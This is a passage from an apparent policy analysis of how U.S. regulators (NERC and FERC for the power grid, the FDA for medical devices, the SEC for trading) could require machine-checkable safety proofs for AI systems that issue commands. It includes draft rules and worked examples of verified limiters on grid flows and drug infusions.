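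The industry has rejected a rather similar demand before. The proposed standard MOD-026-2 concerned whether computer models of generators and other equipment match how the equipment behaves. A regulator would also need to know this before trusting a proof. In 2023, the standard received 26% support in its first ballot and 44% in its second, according to Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in most of Texas. The drafting team then considered making the wording more flexible.

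Section 321 of NERC's rules gives its board a special procedure for standards that FERC has ordered, which sometimes lets the board proceed despite a failed ballot. The board used this power to send FERC a cold-weather standard without ballot approval, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard*. An order from FERC would therefore help an AI standard even if most of the industry opposed it.

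NERC also plans to simplify balloting and create faster routes for urgent standards, according to *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026). NAES, a power-plant services company, reports concerns that merging the voting segments would reduce individual participation and that faster drafting would produce worse standards. NERC put the changes to a ballot in late October 2026, according to Texas RE.

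Once a standard takes effect, NERC or one of its regional bodies can penalise a company for violating it, after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC, and FERC can change or cancel it. The maximum, which FERC adjusts for inflation, was about $1.58 million per violation per day in 2025. A penalty must be reasonably proportionate to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to correct it. A company that ran its AI without a proof but caused no disturbance might therefore pay far less than the maximum.

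Two other powers might matter more than fines. Section 215 allows sanctions that limit a company's activities or operations, so NERC might be able to make a utility switch off an unproved system. FERC can act when a company is "about to engage" in a violation, so it could intervene before the utility switches the system on.

### The closest existing standards

PRC-012 is the standard that comes closest to requiring assurance for automation. It covers remedial action schemes, which automatically take corrective action when they detect certain conditions. For example, a scheme might disconnect a generator if a particular line fails while another is carrying more than 500 megawatts. Before using a new or changed scheme, its owner must submit the design to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The coordinator reviews the design, normally within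 four months, and the owner must resolve any reliability problems the coordinator finds. Planners re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years and consider what would happen if it operated by accident. Owners must also test most schemes at least every six years and analyse each operation or failure to operate.

This is fairly strong evidence when a scheme has a few fixed rules, because engineers can simulate each one. They cannot list the rules of a neural network. An AI redispatch system might also fall outside PRC-012, which covers remedial action schemes. Those respond to predetermined conditions, while the AI would issue orders all day in every condition.

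The standards on operating limits apply whatever software a company uses. Under TOP-001, a transmission operator that exceeds a limit protecting against cascading failures must return within it in a set time of at most 30 minutes. The operator must also ensure that someone assesses the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a component failed. Auditors can ask for logs, measurements and the results of these assessments. Like test results, this evidence covers only situations that have already occurred.

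NERC's standard PER-003 also requires control rooms to employ certified operators, and utilities show compliance mainly with certificates and staff schedules. The standard is designed for control rooms where people make the decisions, and there is no equivalent exam for software. A utility whose AI issued nearly all the orders might still have all the required paperwork if it kept a certified operator on every shift.

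The cybersecurity standard CIP-010 requires companies to control changes to important computer systems and look for unauthorised ones. An auditor would expect records showing who approved a software update and whether it weakened the security controls. For the most critical systems, companies must also test changes before using them. But a retrained AI could pass every security check and still give worse orders than the old version.

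CIP-013 requires a company to have a plan for managing cybersecurity risks from suppliers, for example by checking that software came from the named supplier. The company has to show that it follows the plan, but not that the supplier kept its side of the contract, let alone that the supplier's AI makes safe decisions.

None of these standards demands proof, partly because they were written with simpler automation in mind. Another reason is that the cybersecurity standards do not specify a technology or method and let companies decide how best to comply, according to a February notice by FERC (2026). In the notice, FERC estimates that about 400 companies each spend 600 hours a year, worth $46,380, on the paperwork for nine of these standards. Utilities would probably compare the cost of a proof with existing compliance costs like these, although a blackout would cost far more.

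### Guidance and research since 2024

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and set no requirements. NERC recommended that the human operator have the final say. This is reasonable for a system that makes occasional recommendations, but less useful for one that issues orders every five minutes, because an operator asked to confirm 288 sets of orders a day may soon approve them without much thought.

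The Energy Department has since published research and funded new tools. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper that Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the department, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) found no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector and expected adoption to outpace standards. They suggest that high-consequence uses, such as automatic protection of equipment, may need a fallback and a manual mode. This is similar to the limiter design described earlier, but it wouldn't require anyone to prove that the limiter worked.

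*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission was funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. NERC plans to consider AI in its roadmap for the cybersecurity standards. FERC's main action this year concerned the electricity that data centres use. So the government is paying for AI in control rooms before NERC or FERC has set specific requirements for how it must behave there.

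### Why cloud-hosted AI is hard to use

NERC's cybersecurity standards make it difficult to run a critical AI system in the cloud. They apply to equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. They would almost certainly cover a system that issues redispatch orders every five minutes, but usually not one that helps plan the next day's outages, like the Californian system mentioned earlier.

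A company with qualifying equipment may have to control who can enter the room it is in, connect to it or work on it. This is straightforward for a computer in the company's own control centre, but a cloud provider may run the AI on machines shared among many customers, in buildings that the company's staff never enter. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that the standards assume the utility owns and controls its critical systems. NERC filed the first set with FERC in August 2006.

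This favours small models that a utility can run on its own computers over the leading general-purpose models, which developers usually offer as remote services. An advantage for verification is that a utility running its own copy knows exactly which version the proof covers. A cloud provider might update a model without telling the utility.

NERC is considering a parallel set of "100-series" cybersecurity standards that would make cloud services easier to use. A company could choose between the old and new standards for each system. The new ones would cover services as well as equipment, and would set objectives, such as giving access only to people who need it, while letting each company choose how to meet them. A separate standard would cover where cloud providers may keep data and how they share responsibility with utilities. According to Morgan Lewis, nobody had drafted that standard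 by April 2026, and NERC aimed to complete the project by the end of 2027.

Under the new approach, a utility might have to rely on its provider for much of the evidence. It would need a contract requiring the provider to keep records, report changes and cooperate with audits. Similar terms would help a utility that uses verified AI keep its proof up to date. But the 100-series concerns cybersecurity, so it might allow a utility to connect a remote AI that is well protected against hackers to its control room without evidence that the AI's orders are safe.

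A utility might instead keep the AI in the cloud and put a verified limiter in the control centre. It could argue that the AI no longer counts as critical equipment because the limiter would stop any dangerous order. NERC would have to decide whether to accept this argument. Under the current definition, a company cannot treat equipment as less critical because it has a backup, and NERC might take the same view of a limiter.

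### A draft requirement

A requirement for proof would fit better among NERC's operating standards than its cybersecurity standards. It might read as follows:

> R1. This requirement applies to each Reliability Coordinator, Balancing Authority and Transmission Operator that lets software containing a trained model issue switching or redispatch commands without confirmation by a certified operator. Each such company shall hold a machine-checkable proof that, from every state in its declared operating range, these commands keep all flows within operating limits, both with the grid intact and after any single event on its contingency list. If a flow already exceeds a limit, the proof shall show that no command increases the excess or pushes another flow over its limit. The company shall renew the proof before using a changed model, limiter or grid description. R2. If measured conditions leave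 the declared operating range, the company shall return control to a certified operator or a verified fallback within five minutes.

A contingency is the sudden loss of something the grid depends on, such as a line or a power plant. A balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal in its area. The sentence about existing excesses is necessary because the grid sometimes exceeds a limit after a failure. Without that sentence, if a line's limit were 100 megawatts, the rule would forbid an order that reduced the flow from 110 to 102.

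Suppose a power station sends electricity to a city over two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts. A data centre next to the station uses between 20 and 40 megawatts, and the rest goes to the city. The AI orders the station to produce 180 megawatts. If the data centre is using 20, each line carries 80, which is within the limit. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 160.

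To comply with R1, the software must keep the station's output, g, low enough for one line to carry everything the data centre does not use. If the data centre uses d megawatts, this means g − d ≤ 100. The worst case is d = 20, so the station may produce at most 120 megawatts. The company could comply by placing a verified limiter after the AI to block any order to produce more.

On a real grid, engineers calculate how the flow from a failed line spreads over the others. In a common approximation, the rule for each line ℓ and each possible failure of another line k is

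|f_ℓ + D_ℓk f_k| ≤ F_ℓ,

where f_ℓ and f_k are the flows before the failure, D_ℓk is the share of line k's flow that moves to line ℓ, and F_ℓ is line ℓ's limit. In the example, the share is 1, because the remaining line takes over the whole flow. A grid with 8,000 lines and a list of 5,000 failures requires about 40 million such checks for each set of orders, which a computer can easily complete in five minutes. However, the approximation ignores voltage. The company would need a margin for the error in the flows and a separate, more difficult proof for voltage limits.

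The example also shows how a valid proof can rest on a bad assumption. The limit of 120 megawatts is safe if a line fails while the data centre keeps running. But a fault on a line can briefly disturb the voltage, and some data centres disconnect themselves when that happens. The remaining line would then have to carry all 120 megawatts. If the company counted the two losses as separate events, its proof would still pass the checker. To prevent the overload, the company has to include both losses in its contingency list as a single event, which lowers the maximum output to 100 megawatts.

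### What an auditor would check

The duty would fall on the utility or grid operator, because section 215 covers users, owners and operators of the bulk power system. An AI developer that only sells software is usually none of these. A large grid operator could refuse to buy a system without a proof, but Stewart and colleagues note that smaller utilities often lack the bargaining power to make suppliers change their products. These utilities might have to buy a separate limiter or do without the AI.

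An auditor would check the proof and the software version, then the assumptions. The contingency list and line limits in the proof should match those the company uses for its half-hourly assessments of the grid. If the control room planned for 5,000 failures and the proof covered only 4,000, that would be a violation.

The auditor should also compare the description of the grid with measurements. If the proof assumes that the data centre always uses at least 20 megawatts but the records show it using 5, the assumption is false. The company should then be able to show that it handed over control within five minutes, as R2 requires. The auditor could also inspect passwords and network connections to check whether the AI could send orders that bypass the limiter.

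### Where companies would object

Utilities would probably contest the contingency list most strongly, because each added event can reduce how much cheap power they may use. Including every pair of failures would be safer, but 5,000 single failures make about 12.5 million pairs. A sensible list would contain the pairs with a common cause, such as two lines on the same tower. Engineers would disagree about whether to include some of the other pairs.

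They would also argue about the limits themselves. Many lines can briefly carry more than their normal limit. If each line in the example could carry 120 megawatts for 15 minutes, and the company proved that its software would reduce the flow within that time, the station could produce 140 megawatts instead of 120, as long as the data centre stayed connected. The higher figure is defensible, but it depends on the software reducing the flow in time.

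Another objection is that the rule treats AI unfairly. Grid operators already use conventional optimisation software to calculate dispatch every few minutes, and no standard requires a proof for it. FERC may approve only standards that are not unduly discriminatory, so an AI supplier could ask why its product faces a stricter test. NERC could answer that engineers write the limits into conventional software, whereas a neural network only learns to stay within them. NERC could also extend R1 to all software that issues commands without confirmation. This would be fairer and would avoid disputes over what counts as AI, but it would give many more companies a reason to vote against the standard.

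Some would say that R1 prescribes a method, which NERC usually avoids. NERC could instead set a very low maximum probability of a violation and list proof as one acceptable form of evidence. NERC's standards often give examples of acceptable evidence and allow other kinds, so if this one stated no probability, a company could submit its test results and claim to have complied.

The phrase "without confirmation" also creates a loophole, because a company could avoid the rule by having an operator click a button every five minutes. NERC would need to define confirmation as approval by an operator who has enough time and information to reject the order, and perhaps require companies to report how often operators reject orders.

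### Outside the bulk power system

Section 215 does not cover local distribution or apply in Alaska or Hawaii. This leaves out many promising uses of AI. A company that coordinated 200,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each would control 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large power station. But the batteries would be on local networks, where state utility commissions rather than NERC normally set the rules. Stewart and colleagues add that many smaller utilities have adopted cloud technology quickly, and probably AI, because regulators supervise them less closely.

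New York's Public Service Commission, among the first to ask about AI, decided in September 2026 to make utilities report on their use of it twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). Utilities are using AI to inspect equipment, model outages and serve customers (King, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The regulators were worried about new risks to critical infrastructure, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (2026). The commission should at least be able to tell from the utilities' reports which systems might need stronger evidence.

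States may add their own reliability rules if these do not conflict with NERC's standards. New York has a special right to require greater reliability within its borders, as long as it does not make the grid less reliable elsewhere. It could therefore try a requirement like R1 before NERC adopted one, even for high-voltage lines.

Outside the electricity sector, the Environmental Protection Agency and the states regulate drinking water, while the federal pipeline safety agency and state commissions supervise the safety of gas pipelines. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published guidance on AI for the computers that run physical equipment in these and other industries. Wills outlines its principles in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, including understanding AI and considering how to use it. CISA also recommends human oversight and ways to fail safely. The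 guidance is voluntary, so it does not prevent a water company from letting an unverified AI control its pumps.

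## How the FDA could require it for medical devices

The FDA could require verified AI more directly than NERC or FERC could. It needs no vote from the industry, and companies cannot lawfully sell most moderate- or high-risk devices in the United States until it authorises them. It can also write binding requirements for a whole type of device while deciding one company's application, as it did for automated insulin dosing in 2019. The main difficulty is that nearly all AI devices are authorised by comparison with older products, whose makers did not have to supply a proof.

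### Intended use, risk classes and routes to market

A product is generally a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The law excludes some software, and FDA guidance from January 2026 covers the exclusion for software that supports clinicians' decisions. Because the definition depends on the maker's intent, identical programs can have different legal status. A program that records snoring may be an ordinary phone app if the company sells it as a novelty, but a medical device if the company says it helps detect sleep apnoea.

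A proof would apply only to the intended use. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which alerts doctors to scans that may show a stroke so they look at those scans first. If the alerts are usually right, doctors may begin to treat them as a diagnosis. A proof that the software sends every alert within a minute would not make that use safe.

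American law has sorted medical devices into three classes since 1976. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, which need only general controls like rules on manufacturing quality. General controls are not enough for class II, so the FDA can add special controls for each type of device. Class III contains the riskiest devices, whose makers normally have to supply clinical evidence. Of the 1,247 AI devices in Kim's analysis, only 16 are in class III. The rest are in class II, which includes both software that analyses snoring and software that assesses a stroke within hours of onset.

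There are three main routes to market:

- **Premarket approval** is the route for class III. The maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective.
- **510(k) clearance** takes its name from a section of the law. The maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already lawfully on the market.
- **De Novo classification** is for a new type of device that has no predicate but does not need the controls of class III. The law puts every new type in class III automatically. The FDA can then move it to class I or II, and later products can use it as a predicate.

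According to Kim, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices, or 96%, came through 510(k).

### What "reasonable assurance" requires

For every class of device, the controls must provide "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when the device is used as directed. It is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. Valid evidence ranges from controlled trials to well-documented case histories.

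This standard weighs benefits against risks, whereas a safety specification names something that must never, or almost never, happen. Suppose an insulin system prevents 1,000 dangerous episodes of low glucose a year but causes five overdoses through a software error. It might well pass the FDA's test even though it breaks a rule against overdoses. Conversely, a pump that never delivers insulin would satisfy that rule but be useless. A proof can therefore supplement clinical evidence but cannot replace it.

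### Why comparison with older devices is a problem

To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics or, if they differ, be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no "different questions of safety and effectiveness". If the predicate had no proof, a new device can match it without one. When the FDA requests information about different technology, the law also requires it to consider "the least burdensome means" of showing equivalence. A company asked for proof could reply that its competitor needed only test results.

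The chain of comparisons can span decades, because each cleared device can become the predicate for another. The FDA cleared WRDensity, an AI system for assessing breast density, in 2020. Kim traces its predicates, several of which contained no AI, back to 1991.

Kim's deeper objection is that two neural networks with similar designs may behave differently, even if they were trained on the same data. This is a problem for proofs too, because even if a predicate came with a proof about its neural network, the proof would hold only for the numbers inside that network, and the next company would need a new proof.

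The FDA can avoid these problems with special controls. Under FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the order that covers automated insulin dosing, a product must comply with the special controls to belong to the class II type. Otherwise it falls into class III and needs premarket approval. A special control requiring a proof would therefore apply to every later product of that type, even if its predicate had no proof.

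So far the FDA has made little use of this power for AI. Kim finds that the five largest categories of AI devices, which contain nearly half of all AI devices, have no special controls relevant to AI. Some older categories have none at all. One of these covers both a clamp that holds a patient's head still and the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software errors gave several patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s.

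Kim concludes that the FDA should stop treating AI as a device, and perhaps regulate it as a drug or through a new centre. That would be a large reform and would probably require Congress to act. It seems unnecessary for hazards that engineers can state exactly, such as an overdose from a pump, because the FDA has already written detailed controls for those.

### Assurance cases for infusion pumps

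An infusion pump pushes a drug or another fluid into a patient at a controlled rate. The FDA hoped to reduce recalls and injuries with *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), its guidance for pumps used in hospitals and other health care facilities. In its notice of the guidance, the FDA (2014) recommended that makers submit information through a "safety assurance case framework", which means they should supply evidence and explain why it shows that the pump is safe.

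For example, the case might claim that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose. The maker would list the possible causes, such as a software error, a worn motor, or fluid running freely under gravity, and show how the design deals with each. The evidence might be a code analysis for the software and a bench test for the motor. A reviewer can look for a missing cause, which is hard to do with unconnected test reports.

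A proof would fit easily into an assurance case as the evidence about the software. But guidance is not binding, and an assurance case lets the maker choose its evidence, which is the weakness of management-based rules described earlier. A company could support its claims about the software with tests alone and still follow the recommendation.

### The rules for automated insulin dosing

The insulin rules are stricter because they are regulations. An automated system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and a controller, which is software that sets the pump's insulin dose based on the sensor's readings. Tandem Diabetes Care asked the FDA to classify its pump in October 2018 and its controller in July 2019. The agency set special controls for each within about five months, and other companies' pumps and controllers have to meet them too. NERC would struggle to get a standard through its ballot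 that quickly.

A company that wants to sell a controller has to submit clinical data from the kinds of patients who will use it, and a study showing that they can use it safely. The company must set specifications for the sensors and pumps that may connect to the controller. It also has to supply a "traceability analysis" showing that every hazard is "adequately controlled" and that the company has validated each safeguard in the finished product. This analysis resembles an assurance case because it links every hazard to a safeguard and every safeguard to a test.

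Both products must keep operating safely when they receive data outside the specified bounds. The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) also requires safe treatment to continue if the pump loses contact with the controller, for instance by "reverting to a pre-programmed, safe drug delivery rate". A limiter needs this kind of fallback. The pump must also record every command and every dose, which would help an inspector check whether a proof's assumptions held in use.

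The rules don't require proof, however. The label has to describe the "worst-case pump performance observed during testing", and an observed worst case may be far from the true one, as it was in the power-flow research described earlier. A pump is simpler than a power grid, so the gap may well be smaller, but the test results alone can't show this.

Much also depends on judgement. The controller rule repeatedly uses the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so a reviewer could perhaps ask for a proof of some safeguards without any change to the text. The summary for the 780G insulin pump, in a database run by the consulting firm Innolitics, states that "all risks have been reduced as far as possible" and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Companies continue to use these rules. The FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm about six months after receiving the application (FDA, 2025).

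### How well the FDA vets AI devices now

The FDA's list of AI devices grew from fewer than 700 in 2023 to 1,247 by 28 August 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). The total is probably higher now, since the agency authorised 235 devices in 2024 alone, by Kim's count.

Few of these devices have gone through a prospective clinical study, in which researchers choose the patients and measures before observing the results. Joshi and colleagues, cited by Kim, found in 2024 that makers had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of authorised AI devices. About half have some publicly reported study of clinical performance, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but these studies often lack the details needed to judge whether the results apply to other patients.

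*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared recalled devices with others among 950 that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recall events, mostly for errors in diagnosis or measurement, as MedTech Dive reports. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

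The lead author told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials, but the same is true of AI devices in general, so this alone does not show that devices without trials are recalled more often. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices. Only 13 of the 43 (30%) had a reported study of clinical performance, compared with about half of all devices. A later survival analysis, which accounted for how long each device had been on the market, also found a higher rate of recall among devices missing information about clinical studies.

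These studies can't show that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because careful companies may both run more studies of their devices and write better software. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault, so a bad device that few hospitals use may never be recalled. Still, the association is a good reason to doubt that comparing a device with an older product is enough.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng, whose 2022 review Kim also cites, found that 70 of 86 AI systems for reading medical images performed worse on data from sources not used in their development. A few lost more than 20% of their accuracy. A proof would rarely have caught this, because the proofs now available for image networks show that an answer is stable, not that it is right. For diagnostic devices, the FDA would probably gain more from requiring clinical studies at several hospitals than from requiring proofs.

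### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The paper contains 26 questions for the public and sets no policy. It does not address whether FDA already has the legal powers to carry out the ideas. In its press release, FDA (2026) said the resulting approach could become a model for regulators around the world. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took several years to appear.

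The paper places each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, with four levels: providing information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Telling a patient how to adjust a daily insulin dose carries much more, even though the software only produces text. This still counts as an instruction if the software adds "talk to your doctor." Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower in risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

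These axes would help the FDA decide where to require proof. The strongest candidates are systems that act alone and can do severe harm, because nobody is there to catch their errors. But Covington points out that the paper does not connect the axes to the three device classes or specify how much evidence each position on them would require.

The FDA suggests two kinds of evidence before a device is sold. *Benchmarking* means running the finished device through standard sets of test cases. These would cover safety, clinical skill and performance across different patients and conditions, with extra tests for devices that carry out tasks in several steps. *Clinical confirmation* means checking the device in realistic use, for example by running it silently alongside doctors or trying it on actors playing patients. The FDA might want a prospective study for some devices, but the law firm WSGR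 notes that it may not require one in every case.

All these methods sample the device's behaviour. As Innolitics describes it, the FDA reasons that nobody can test an open-ended device on every case it might meet, just as nobody tests doctors that way. This is sensible, but sampling limits what the results can establish. If a chatbot answers 3,000 independent test questions without a dangerous mistake, the 3/n rule supports a failure rate below about one in 1,000. A million similar questions from patients could still produce up to 1,000 dangerous answers.

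A company normally starts by writing down what its device must do, and derives from this the results that count as a pass. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the paper does not discuss how to write such requirements for generative AI, and suggests that this should come before any discussion of testing. The gap matters even more for verification, because without written requirements there is no specification to prove that the device meets.

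The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this trade and says it would save those companies time and money. Lenz says the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. In April 2026, the agency cited the limits of monitoring when it refused to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

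Relying on monitoring looks unwise for a system that controls a drug infusion. Monitoring can reveal that a chatbot's advice is gradually getting worse, but it detects a fatal overdose only after the patient has received it.

### How the comments divide

The FDA received more than 500 comments. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes the advice as competing. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and device companies all commented.

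One dispute is over who should be responsible for the safety and performance of AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing providers want it to be developers, because they are best placed to evaluate their own tools. A requirement for proof would fit this view well, because the duty would fall on the company that has the code. In electricity, it would fall on a utility that may have bought the software from someone else.

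Business groups are more concerned about new categories and burdens. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes as a way to think about risk, but opposes using them as a new classification system. The Chamber fears that a small change in how a company describes its device could greatly change what the FDA demands. Companies might then design devices to avoid a stricter category instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber also objects to presuming that a function is riskier because patients use it.

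A proof requirement would create such a boundary, since a company either has to supply a proof or does not. The FDA could reduce the problem by tying the requirement to a concrete fact, such as whether software can change a pump's rate without anyone's confirmation, which is much harder to disguise than whether the software informs or directs.

The Chamber also wants the FDA to test devices on specific clinical tasks rather than for general "competency". The Chamber does not ask for proof, but its proposal would make verification easier where a task has exact limits.

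An earlier consultation, on how AI devices perform in use, produced a similar split. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. The AMA, which represents American doctors, has called for oversight that is based on risk but also supports innovation.

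### A special control for drug infusions

The FDA could write a special control for any AI that adjusts a drug infusion:

> (1) This control applies to a device in which a trained model can change a drug's infusion rate without a person's confirmation. (2) The maker must submit a machine-checkable proof that, whatever the model outputs, the amount of drug in the patient's body will not exceed the limit on the label. (3) The proof must cover the slowest rate at which patients in the labelled population clear the drug, the largest pump error in the specifications, all doses from other sources, and lost or false data. (4) The maker must submit clinical evidence for the limit and for these assumptions. (5) If the device detects that an assumption no longer holds, it must alert a person and switch to a validated safe rate.

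Suppose the label sets a limit of 10 milligrams. The AI proposes a dose every five minutes, and in that time even the slowest patients clear at least 2% of the drug in their bodies. The pump may deliver up to 5% more than the software orders. A limiter keeps a cautious estimate, E, of the amount of drug in the body. After ordering a dose c, it updates the estimate to

E′ = 0.98E + 1.05c,

and it blocks or reduces any dose that would make E′ exceed 10. If E is 9.5, for example, the drug remaining after five minutes will be at most 9.31 milligrams. That leaves room for 0.69, so the limiter can order about 0.65. If the AI asks for 2 milligrams, the patient gets 0.65.

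The proof is short. If the true amount is at most E at some moment, then five minutes later at most 98% of it remains and the pump has added at most 1.05c, so the true amount is at most E′. The limiter keeps E′ at or below 10. As long as the first estimate was no lower than the true amount, the same reasoning applies at every later step, whatever the AI proposes. The company would also have to prove that the limiter's code follows this rule, including when the computer rounds numbers.

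As with the limiter on the power line, the company could retrain the AI without a new proof. It might list such updates in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission. An FDA reviewer could run the proof checker and then spend most of the review on the medical assumptions.

If those assumptions are wrong, the limiter could allow an overdose even though the proof is valid. If a patient with failing kidneys cleared only 1% of the drug every five minutes, the limiter could let the amount climb to nearly 20 milligrams within about a day. The company would need good data on patients who clear the drug slowly, and would have to exclude from the label anyone who might fall outside the assumed range. If a nurse gave an extra dose by hand and nobody recorded it, the estimate would be too low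 from then on.

The limiter's caution can also leave a patient with too little of the drug. At the highest steady rate it allows, a patient who clears 4% of the drug every five minutes would settle at about 5 milligrams, even if 8 would work better. The company could use blood tests to set a clearance rate for each patient, but would then have to show that the tests never overestimate how fast the patient clears the drug. It would also need a minimum dosing rate for drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, such as those that keep up blood pressure.

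A limit on the insulin dose is much easier to prove than a limit on the dose's effect, because a proof that glucose never falls too low would have to cover missed meals, exercise and illness. The special control therefore prevents gross overdoses, and the FDA relies on clinical trials for the rest.

Manufacturers would probably say that this goes beyond "reasonable assurance", especially for products that have already been tested on patients. The FDA could answer that such tests can miss rare overdoses. Suppose a trial follows 1,000 patients for 90 days, with a dose every five minutes and no overdose. Even if we generously treat each dose as independent, the 3/n rule means that the true rate could still be about one overdose in nine million doses. If 300,000 people then used the system, there could be ten overdoses a day. A fairly small proof could rule this out, which no affordable trial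 could do.

They might also argue about what counts as a trained model. Kim suggests scrutinizing neural networks more closely and treating simple linear models like ordinary software, because people can examine how each part of a linear model affects the result. A dose limit would be simpler if it covered every automatic controller. An overdose is equally dangerous whichever kind of program causes it, and the limiter costs about the same.

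### Why a diagnostic chatbot is different

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that tells patients what may be causing their symptoms. (A general-purpose chatbot may not be a medical device.) An obvious specification is that it must never tell someone having a heart attack to stay at home. But a heart attack happens in the patient's body, and the chatbot receives only the patient's words. To prove that the chatbot meets this specification, engineers would need a world model describing everything that people having heart attacks might type, including people who leave out the most important symptom.

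The company could prove something simpler, for instance that the chatbot recommends emergency care whenever a message contains the words "chest pain". This rule would miss a patient who wrote that their arm felt heavy and they were sweating. And if 50 out of 1,000 people who mentioned chest pain were having heart attacks, it would send the other 950 to hospital unnecessarily. The FDA's paper counts needless escalation as a harm, yet a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would satisfy the original specification.

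A cautious assumption about the infusion means that some patients receive only part of their dose. The chatbot has no similar safety margin, because advice that is cautious for one illness may be dangerous for another. Telling patients to stop a medicine until they see a doctor might protect one person from a side effect and cause a stroke in someone else. Benchmarks and clinical studies are the best evidence available for the chatbot, and the FDA would be right to ask for them instead of a proof.

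Some products combine the two. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, supervised by clinicians. It may not yet be on sale, since MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the outputs of generative AI can vary and evolve, unlike those of more traditional software. A fixed protocol does not have this problem, so the FDA could require a proof that the protocol's doses stay within limits, as well as clinical tests of the conversation. The tests would have to check whether the chatbot correctly passes on what the patient says, because a protocol that receives the wrong glucose reading can choose the wrong dose without breaking any of its rules.

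## How trading rules could require it

Financial regulators are closer to requiring verified AI than those in electricity or medicine, because the SEC's Market Access Rule (15c3-5) has required American brokers since 2011 to run automatic checks that limit the orders trading software can send to an exchange. However, brokers don't have to prove that the checks work.

### What an order has to pass

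A hedge fund usually reaches an exchange through a broker and trades under the broker's identifier. Before the SEC's market access rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to the exchange with no checks, a practice known as "naked" access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, describes a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

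Suppose a fund's AI now asks to buy 10,000 shares at $20. The broker's system must check the order in several ways:

1. **Credit and capital.** The order must not take the fund past its credit limit with the broker, or the broker past its own capital limit. If the fund has a limit of $5 million and has used $4.9 million, the system should reject this $200,000 order.
2. **Errors.** The price and size must be plausible, and the order must not look like an accidental duplicate. The system must also catch bursts of orders that are individually reasonable but excessive together.
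3. **Legal conditions.** The order must meet every legal requirement that applies before entry. For example, a broker generally needs reasonable grounds to believe that it can borrow a share before selling it short, which means selling a share it does not own.
4. **Restrictions.** The broker and the fund must both be allowed to trade that security.

The broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorised people and make sure that surveillance staff receive an immediate report of each completed trade.

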